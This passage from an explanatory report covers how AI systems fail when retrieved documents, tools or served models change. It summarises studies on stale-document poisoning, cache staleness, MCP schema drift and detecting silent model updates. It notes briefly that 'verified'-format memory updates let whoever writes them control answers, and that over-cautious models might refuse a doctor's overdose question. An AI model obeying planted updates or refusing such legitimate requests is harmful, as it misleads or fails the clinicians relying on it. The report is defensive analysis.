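| Year only | No | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| "Most current" | No | 60.8% | 34.0% |
| Year only | Yes | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76.5% | 66.0% |

Operators have good reason to tell a model to trust retrieved documents over its training, since current documents can correct outdated knowledge. But the same instruction makes the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the document is outdated.

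With both the label and the instruction, poisoning rates across four open models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 17% to 35% in software and 41% to 54% in platform policy. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct answers in medicine, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 66%.

GPT-5.5, a newer and more knowledgeable model, was also vulnerable. Without documents, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). It lost fewer correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small. The researchers compared different wordings only on the two small models, so how much of GPT-5.5's loss depended on the wording is unknown.

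Identifying a document as outdated does not reliably prevent a model from answering incorrectly. When asked to judge the documents' status, Llama 3.1 8B classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate test that instructed it to follow the document, it answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly after receiving documents it had classified as superseded. Similarly, in HoH, Ouyang and colleagues found that 35.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers were wrong when it identified the old passage as outdated but failed to identify the new one as current.

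These poisoning rates do not show how often deployed systems fail. The model received a single document, while a real search usually returns several passages, possibly including a current one. The researchers also wrote each document as a brief statement of the old recommendation, based on an official source. A full guideline would contain more clues to its age. Most of the detailed results come from open models released in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

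### Dates and expiry dates

An obvious response is to tell the model how old each document is. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old advice had stopped applying. For each reversal, a model received the same document and question twice and chose between the old and new answers. Only the date on which the question was supposedly asked changed. On one date the old advice was still valid, and on the other it had been superseded.

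A model that handled time correctly would choose the old answer on the earlier date and the new answer on the later one. The score is the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the date made no overall difference. In two further versions of the test, the researchers also stated in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

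| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A guideline from 2019 may still be in force in 2025, so its date does not show whether it has been replaced. The model would have to know that already. If the guideline has an expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates, which the larger models did almost perfectly.

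Experiments on the two larger models' internal calculations support this explanation. When the researchers copied the values a model had computed for the earlier question date into its processing of the later one, the model's preference moved back towards the old answer. Copying the values for the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare. These experiments covered only 20 questions per model, all of which the model already handled correctly.

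### Better ranking, expiry dates and removal

An operator can try to keep outdated text from reaching the model by ranking newer documents higher. In the same study, researchers built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. They scored each document as 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency, plus 0.1 if the text explicitly mentioned that something had been superseded. Recency ran from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest.

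With accurate dates, this ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. But poisoning rates had started at 61% to 70%, so more than half of the previously correct answers still became wrong. Without dates, the effect was small, and in one case poisoning rose slightly. With incorrect dates, the ranking never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

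Dates can easily become wrong in ordinary use. If the hospital moved its guidelines to a new server and every file received that day's date, an application that relies on file dates would treat a withdrawn guideline as new.

Expiry dates are more useful to a capable model, but someone has to supply them. Guidelines rarely include the date they will be replaced, so the hospital can usually enter an expiry date only after the replacement appears. At that point it could remove the old guideline instead. Keeping it with an expiry date makes sense mainly if staff also need to ask about earlier advice, for example when they review a past treatment.

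Software can do some of this work. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as a drug, its maximum dose and the number of milligrams. When a newer value arrives for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old one. Yadav, who has a commercial interest in the system, reports that ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, while the new system did so about 0% of the time.

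Like knowledge editing, the method works better for single values, such as software versions and dose limits, than for most medical guidance. It also requires a way to determine which statement is newer.

Another approach is to record how versions of a document relate to each other. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites one such system, VersionRAG, which correctly answered 90% of questions about versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

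### Stored answers

Correcting the index does not correct answers that the application has already stored. Many applications keep answers in a cache and reuse them for similar questions to avoid another search and another call to the model. If the assistant stored an answer about the blood thinner last week, it may still show a doctor the old dose after the hospital has replaced the guideline and refreshed the index.

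Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, estimated how quickly web pages change after answers based on them are stored. They collected pages for 8,072 questions and fetched them again at intervals of up to a week. They used the changes to calculate half-lives, the time by which content has a 50% chance of having changed. The half-life was 22 days for questions about supposedly timeless facts, 16 days for slowly changing ones, 15 hours for finance and news, and 3 hours for live scores and prices.

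In 5.2% to 14.9% of cases in a simulation at 24 hours, three existing kinds of cache reused answers whose source pages had changed. A cache that accounted for the half-lives reduced this to 3.3%, and one with a trained predictor reduced it to 0.1%. A small language model judged most changes harmless, with only 34.3% of 396 affecting the answer. A cache can also check with a website whether a page has changed, but only 11.3% of servers returned the standard response confirming that it has not.

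The hospital could instead check each stored answer against the current documents before reusing it. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by changing numbers in documents after a cache had stored answers based on them. An ordinary cache then gave wrong stored answers to 35.0% of questions in one collection and 51.5% in another. Some may have been wrong from the start, because the cache also gave wrong answers to 15.5% of repeated questions in the first collection when no document had changed.

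Shah's safer cache ran a fresh search and reused an answer only if it passed four checks. The most important check was whether the answer's words appeared in the newly retrieved text. Wrong stored answers fell to 0% and 1.5%, but the cache reused answers for only 0.5% and 2.0% of questions. Across the tests, typical response times were 4% to 7% longer than with no cache, so the checks removed most of the cache's benefit.

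### Precomputed memory

An application can also store the model's internal reading of a document, so the model does not have to process the whole text for every question. Shepard (2026) calls this precomputed memory. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* tested whether an operator could correct it by adding a short update. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and texts about invented people and projects, each with one outdated fact. Shepard kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the old one.

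Given a single correction, the model correctly answered questions that required combining two facts only about 34% of the time. The result was almost the same when the model read the old text afresh, so adding a correction notice beside an old guideline may not be enough even in ordinary retrieval. When the correction was one of 512 updates supplied together, accuracy fell to 9%. Selecting the most relevant updates raised it to 23.5%. Accuracy was higher on questions about a single fact, but reached only about 80% at best.

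Corrections worked much better when they repeated the user's question and labelled the answer as verified. The model then used the correction 92.4% of the time. It also used false answers in the same format 87.7% of the time, so anyone able to write such updates could largely control what the model answered. This format requires the operator to know the question in advance.

Shepard therefore treats these corrections as a stopgap between rebuilds. For a compressed form of memory that requires training, the least demanding rebuild that preserved quality took about half the resources needed to train a new memory from scratch. Updates that skipped the older material took about one-fifteenth of the resources of a full retraining, but after 13 of them the memory was not measurably better than one with no updates.

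## What happens when the tools an AI system calls change?

An operator decides when to replace the documents in its index, but another company can change a tool without asking. The consequences can also be more serious, because tools let an AI system act as well as answer. An agent may be able to publish code or alter a database, and an update to the tool can change what the same request does.

### How a model calls a tool

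A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a tool itself. The application gives it a list of available tools along with the user's question. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and marks which are required. To use a tool, the model writes a call with the tool's name and argument values. Other software runs the call and returns the result to the model.

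The entry for the dose calculator in the hospital's medicines assistant might list age, weight and kidney function as inputs. The model isn't given the calculator's code, so it depends on this entry for information about what the calculator does.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for these exchanges. A supplier publishes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, and any application that supports the standard can use it. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported in July that its main development kits were getting nearly half a billion downloads a month.

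The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), lets a server change its list of tools at any time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers notify applications that have subscribed to such changes. Applications may also keep a copy of the list for a period the server sets, five minutes in the specification's example. A model can therefore write a call from an outdated list.

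### Loud breakage and silent change

Some changes cause calls to a tool to fail with an error. MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that no longer exists, from execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Applications should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct the call and try again.

The same change can produce an error or pass silently, depending on the tool's schema. Renaming the kidney-function field in the dose calculator is a silent change only if the new field is optional and the calculator ignores the old name. If the new field is required, the calculator returns an error and no dose.

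Public MCP servers often break outright. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested servers listed on the hosting platform Smithery every week for 12 weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The paper attributes the decline mainly to compatibility conflicts after updates. The tests covered live services, but on only one platform. In the published histories of 515 servers, the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

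Silent changes are harder to count because they produce no error, and agents often miss their effects. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs after API changes, cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

### One call with two meanings

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, has an MCP server with a tool for creating repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. An optional field called "private" controls who can see the new repository. A call that leaves out this field creates a public repository in version 1.3 of the server but a private one in version 1.4.

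GitHub changed the default in June 2026 as a safety measure. SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed the change in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, warning that agents could accidentally expose source code and its history. The change also updated the tool's description and schema to show the new default.

The safer default created a new risk, which *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examined. A model that reads the description in version 1.4 can correctly leave out the field when a user wants a private repository. If the operator returns to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval, the approved call will create a public repository. The same thing can happen during a gradual update, when some of the operator's servers run the old version and some run the new one. An ordinary call doesn't identify which version's description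 the model read.

Kim and Kang describe "schema-epoch drift", which occurs when a model writes a tool call in one epoch and the call runs in another, where it has a different effect on security. An epoch is a particular combination of a tool's description, software and security-relevant settings.

The problem also occurred in tests with unmodified releases. In one test, software distributed calls at random among two servers running version 1.3 and two running version 1.4. Every call written for version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 requested a public repository. In another test, the model read a stored copy of the version 1.4 description, and all the servers returned to version 1.3 before the call ran. Every delayed call again requested a public repository.

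Kim and Kang found similar reversals in four other tools:

| Tool | Version the model read about | Where the call ran | Result | Did the description differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: create a repository | 1.4.0 | 1.3.0 | Public repository instead of private | Yes |
| Azure: create a Redis database | 2.0.0-beta.32 | 2.0.0-beta.31 | Public network access on instead of off | Yes |
| Reference Git: compare versions of code | 2025.12.18 | 2025.11.25 | Wrote a file instead of rejecting the call | No |
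| DBHub: query a database | 0.22.6 | 0.22.2 | Changed the database despite read-only mode | No |
| OpenClaw: list tasks | 1.7.0 | A different session after reconnecting | Listed another session's task instead of an empty list | No |

The Azure case closely resembles GitHub's. Version beta.31 of Microsoft's server always turned on public network access. Version beta.32 added a setting for it and left access off by default. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls.

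In the Git and DBHub cases, each newer version had fixed a security flaw. Returning to an older version brought the flaw back, although the tool's description was the same in both versions.

All five cases are laboratory reconstructions using real software. Kim and Kang recorded the requests to GitHub and Azure on their own machines, so they never created a public repository or an exposed database. Git and DBHub had both published security advisories about their flaws, so the flaws existed in released software. But Kim and Kang report no incident in which schema-epoch drift harmed a user, and GitHub's proposal warns of accidental publication without describing a case.

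### Why comparing descriptions misses these changes

An application could compare each new tool list with the one the user approved, and ask for approval again if anything differed. This check would not help with Git, DBHub or OpenClaw, because the relevant descriptions were identical. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that descriptions can also become outdated when developers update a tool's code, a problem its analysis could not measure.

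Even when a tool's description does change, reading the new one does not alter a call the model has already written. Kim and Kang showed this with GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool with a default recipient. While each call waited for permission, they changed the default and notified the application that the tool list had changed. The application kept the original call, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient.

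Comparing descriptions can also produce many unnecessary approval requests. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. Asking users to approve every changed definition of an existing tool would have produced 2,004 requests, including 807 for changes only to a description or title.

Asking only when an update would make old calls invalid would have reduced the number of requests to 617. But it would have missed 412 updates that kept old calls valid while letting the tool accept something new. For example, an update to Desktop Commander, which runs commands on a user's computer, let the agent choose which command interpreter to use, so a rule that blocked dangerous commands in one interpreter might not work in another. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the updates expanded an argument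 that controlled what a tool acted on, where it sent data or how it ran. Most of these came from a few servers.

Their own rule requires approval whenever a new schema might allow something the old one did not. It would have caught all 412 updates with 645 approval requests, though Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even this number could lead users to approve requests without reading them. They also surveyed eight applications, development kits and scanners that work with MCP. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine requested approval again when a tool's schema expanded. None of the rules they tested could detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its schema stayed the same.

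### Explicit arguments, pinning and formation-consistent dispatch

The simplest protection is to state important choices explicitly. A call that includes "private: true" creates a private repository in both versions of GitHub's server. This works only if someone knows which fields matter and both versions support them. Azure's beta.31 did not use the network setting, so Kim and Kang could not classify a call as safe even if it explicitly turned network access off. Explicit arguments also do not help when a database tool fails to enforce its read-only mode.

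Another option is version binding, or exact pinning, which runs each call only on the tool version whose description the model read. This prevents the GitHub reversal. But once the operator retires that version, every waiting call fails, including calls that would have been safe on the other version.

Kim and Kang designed formation-consistent dispatch to keep the safe calls. It works in four steps:

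1. When the model writes a call, the application records the description the model read and the exact software and settings behind it.
2. If the operator has another version ready, a checker predicts what this particular call would do there. It authorises that version as a substitute only if every predicted effect is within what the user approved.
3. The call runs on the original version while that version is available. The substitute can run it only after the operator has fully retired the original.
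4. A final check confirms the software and settings immediately before the action. If neither authorised version can run the call, the call fails and the model must write a new one.

The safety argument in the second step has two parts. The checker tests whether the tool's predicted effects fall within the approved ones. A person who has reviewed the relevant part of the tool's source code must judge whether the prediction covers everything the tool might do.

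Kim and Kang compared the approaches using six calls that a user had approved for GitHub's version 1.4. Three included "private: true" and three left out the field. The researchers then retired version 1.4, leaving only version 1.3:

| Rule | Completed with "private: true" | Completed without the field | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
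| Allow version 1.3 for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

The method requires considerable preparation because a specialist must write and review a profile of each tool's code. Four profiles covered 29 of 32 official releases without changes to the profiles. The other three, all releases of DBHub, had reorganised code that the profile could not handle, so the system referred them to a person.

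On a single machine, the checks typically added less than half a millisecond to a call. In a system spread across three machines, they added about 10 milliseconds to calls sent one at a time. With 32 calls running at once, the system completed 62.7% as many calls per second as a comparable system without the checks. If the shared record of versions becomes unavailable, no new calls can run.

The method also needs reliable information about the software that carries out each call. A hospital whose dose calculator runs on the supplier's computers would need the supplier's cooperation to get it. The method protects only calls that the model wrote before the switch to another version. If the supplier changes the calculator's behaviour but not its description, calls written after the change will use the new behaviour.

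### Renamed fields, outdated descriptions and look-alike tools

Changing how a tool is presented can also cause errors, even when the tool still does the same thing. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* by renaming fields, adding outdated examples to descriptions and adding tools with similar descriptions. They then tried to fix the errors without retraining the model.

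Their repair software checks whether a call names an available tool and has the right fields. If not, it sends the model a list of the errors and asks for a corrected call to the same tool. If the model did not name a tool, the software first asks it to choose one. The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on samples from two public benchmarks:

| Result | DICE-BENCH (300 conversations) | BFCL (200 requests) |
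|---|---|---|
| Previously correct calls that became wrong | 22 | 45 |
| Of these, calls that repair corrected | 19 | 33 |
| Accuracy after the changes | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Accuracy after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |

The accuracy gains also include 10 and 12 calls, respectively, that the model had got wrong even before the changes. Trying again without the list of errors raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Repair used 33% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on DICE-BENCH and 47% more on BFCL. In a timed run on BFCL, it added about 3.5 seconds per request on average.

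Of three changes tested separately on DICE-BENCH, adding one look-alike tool reduced accuracy the most, by 4.7 percentage points. Outdated examples reduced it by 1.3 points and renamed fields by 0.7. All three together reduced it from 76.3% to 71.3%. Renaming may have had little effect because the model saw the new names in the schema. An application that kept an old copy of the schema would not give the model those names.

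Results varied between models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on BFCL fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Repair raised it to 86.0%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Llama 4 Scout often failed to name a tool, and repair fixed only 1 of its 11 newly wrong calls.

This kind of repair works mainly on calls that are visibly invalid or incomplete. These made up 20 of the 22 calls that became wrong on DICE-BENCH and all 45 on BFCL. A call that leaves out GitHub's optional "private" field would pass a check for such errors. The changes were also synthetic, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 real changes announced by Notion and Stripe and found that nine of the real changes were the same or similar.

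Larger models also did worse when Liu and colleagues made more extensive changes. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to modify 123 MCP servers over five rounds while preserving the tools' original functions. Another model graded the agents' work from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. New tools and rewritten descriptions were among the most damaging changes.

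In one example, an agent had found all the trains between Beijing and Shanghai by searching for the city names. A revised tool description then mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up codes and searched between only two stations, missing the other trains.

In another test, with real older versions of 50 servers, the same three models scored 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. This supports the finding that agents are sensitive to a tool's version. It doesn't show that real updates usually make agents worse, because the agents performed better on the newer tools.

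False descriptions can do more damage than the outdated examples that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered tools in several ways and measured the effect on the model Hunyuan-3-High. False descriptions reduced its success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for adding a fake tool and 5.3 for removing a real one. One file-reading tool, for example, was falsely described as able to open only certain types of file. Each type of change was tested only about 20 times, and the tasks differed between types. Xu and colleagues suggest that false descriptions are more harmful because the tool still runs and returns no error.

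They also examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed after they changed its tools, instructions or other information. The model had completed the same tasks without these changes. In 27 of the 30 runs, its written reasoning contained no mention of a possible problem.

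## What happens when a provider changes the model, and can customers tell?

A provider can change a model without changing the name that customers' programs use to request it. Providers announce some of these changes in advance and explain others only after users complain. Researchers have developed two cheap ways for outsiders to detect changes, but neither shows whether the model's answers have become worse.

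### What can change behind one name

A program asks for a model by name, and many names include a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A dated name suggests that the provider will keep serving the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that customers have no practical way to check. A provider could change:

- the weights, through further training, for example to block a new method of evading the model's safety rules
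- the numerical precision, by storing the weights with fewer digits to save money (called quantization)
- the hardware, or the software that runs the model on it
- the routing, which decides which servers, or even which model, receive a request
- the default effort, which sets how long the model reasons if the customer has not chosen a level
- the system prompt, in a finished product such as a chatbot

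A changed system prompt alone can cause an incident. Chauvin and colleagues cite three cases from 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Providers intend some model names to refer to different models over time. In January 2026 Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May it pointed the same name at Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator that uses such a name has accepted that the model will change, but its program will not show when this happens.

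### Retirement and automatic replacement

Even an operator that pins a dated version must eventually move. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI promise minimum notice periods, while Google's recent notices have varied:

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
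|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; previews may get as little as 2 weeks | The model no longer accepts them |
| Google | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | A different model answers them |

OpenAI may shorten its periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's dates do not cover platforms run by partners, such as Amazon Bedrock, which set their own.

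Retiring a model does not always cause the failed requests that Kim described, because Google can have another model answer them. On 18 September 2026, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, the company deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November. From 1 December, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered requests for it. Gemini 4 Carbon will answer requests for Gemini 4 Argon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon became generally available on 13 October.

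If the hospital's medicines assistant was set to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the start of December it could have been running on a replacement that nobody at the hospital had tested. The replacement rejects certain settings that the old model accepted, so the change would be noticeable in some programs. Others would keep running with no sign that the model had changed, even though its retirement had been announced. Anthropic's error would stop the assistant, which is worse for a doctor who needs an answer immediately, but the hospital would know about the problem at once.

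### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of two versions of one model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same eight tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

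The models were prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4's March version did so, in replies that averaged 638 characters. The June version skipped the reasoning, and its replies averaged four characters. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime). Because half of the numbers were composite, it got about half of the answers right.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed many readers' conclusion that this proved GPT-4 had become less intelligent. They argued that a model's capability differs from its behaviour, because a model gains its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training but may not display them in response to a particular prompt. They also criticised the test, which in the original version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime (TechTalks, *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities*, 2023). They found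 that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and that the decline disappeared when they tested composite numbers instead.

The figures above come from a revised version of the study that used 500 numbers of each kind, so the choice of numbers does not explain the whole drop. But the revision also supports the distinction between capability and behaviour. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Most of the gap therefore arose because the June version no longer followed that instruction.

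This distinction affects how an operator can fix an application more than it affects the harm to users. The application sends the prompt its operator wrote, so if a new version of the model stops following that prompt, users get wrong answers even if the model could answer correctly with a different one. The operator may be able to fix the problem by rewording the prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to get the same capability.

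Chen and colleagues also measured safety behaviour, by asking the models sensitive or dangerous questions and counting direct answers. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. The provider's two models moved in opposite directions over the same three months, so an operator cannot assume that each update makes a model more cautious. More caution can also do harm, because a stricter model might refuse to tell a doctor treating an overdose which dose is dangerous. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

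OpenAI had given the March and June versions separate names, so the study shows how far two known versions can differ. It is not evidence that a provider changed a model under a fixed name.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of changes that made its Claude models worse for users. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025:

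| Bug | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained errors |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, late August to early September; Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

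At first, the routing error affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and the share began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users were affected more than others, because anyone sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

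The compiler bug had been latent for months. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, here Google's TPU. When Claude picks its next token, the serving software ranks the candidates by probability. Some steps of that calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different candidates first, and the most probable one could be dropped. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for one symptom. On 26 August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. That bug was intermittent. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

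Anthropic's log *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company opened a public incident in the first week of September, about a month after the first bug. McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. The company's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, a difficulty Willison also singled out in *Anthropic* (2025). The three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

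Anthropic replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed, and added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, thought this relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ quotes him as saying that the published test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, whereas an ordinary software test would have checked them automatically.

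### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK but not the API, so a hospital using Claude through the API would have avoided them. The 2025 bugs, however, had reached API customers too.

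On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back to high effort. Most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

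The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It arose only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

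On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

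These were different kinds of oversight. Anthropic knew the drawback of lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug appeared only under a condition that the tests did not reproduce, and the first set of evaluations for the length limit was too narrow. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has promised to have more of its staff use the public version. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a longer trial and a gradual release. Engineers also gave the faulty code to two Claude models to review. Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

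The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which apparent declines in a model often come from the tools or infrastructure around it. Anthropic's two accounts of its own faults fit this pattern, but they do not show how common such faults are at providers that publish less. In both cases, user complaints led the company to problems that its own tests had missed.

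### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A customer could check a rented model for changes by asking it the same test questions every day, but this gets expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, called log probabilities. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and −0.5 means a probability of about 61%.

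A change to the weights usually affects nearly all of the model's calculations, so even an arbitrary prompt can reveal it. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They cannot simply check whether the numbers are identical, because a model's log probabilities fluctuate slightly depending on which chips handle the request and which other requests they are processing. The method therefore compares averages:

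1. Send the prompt N times now and N times later, and record the log probabilities of the top tokens each time. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
2. Calculate each token's average in the first group (aᵢ) and in the second (bᵢ).
3. Calculate the test statistic, S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n, where n is the number of different tokens seen.
4. Mix all 2N replies together, split them at random into two new groups and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

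Suppose only two tokens appear. Their averages are −0.5 and −1.5 in the first group, and −0.6 and −1.2 in the second. The differences are 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. If only 1 in 1,000 random splits produces a value that large, ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. The accuracy score below is the probability that a method gives a higher reading to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

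| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in overall accuracy. Tracking was clearly more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were deleted.

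### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints across ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They could not know when a real change had occurred, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

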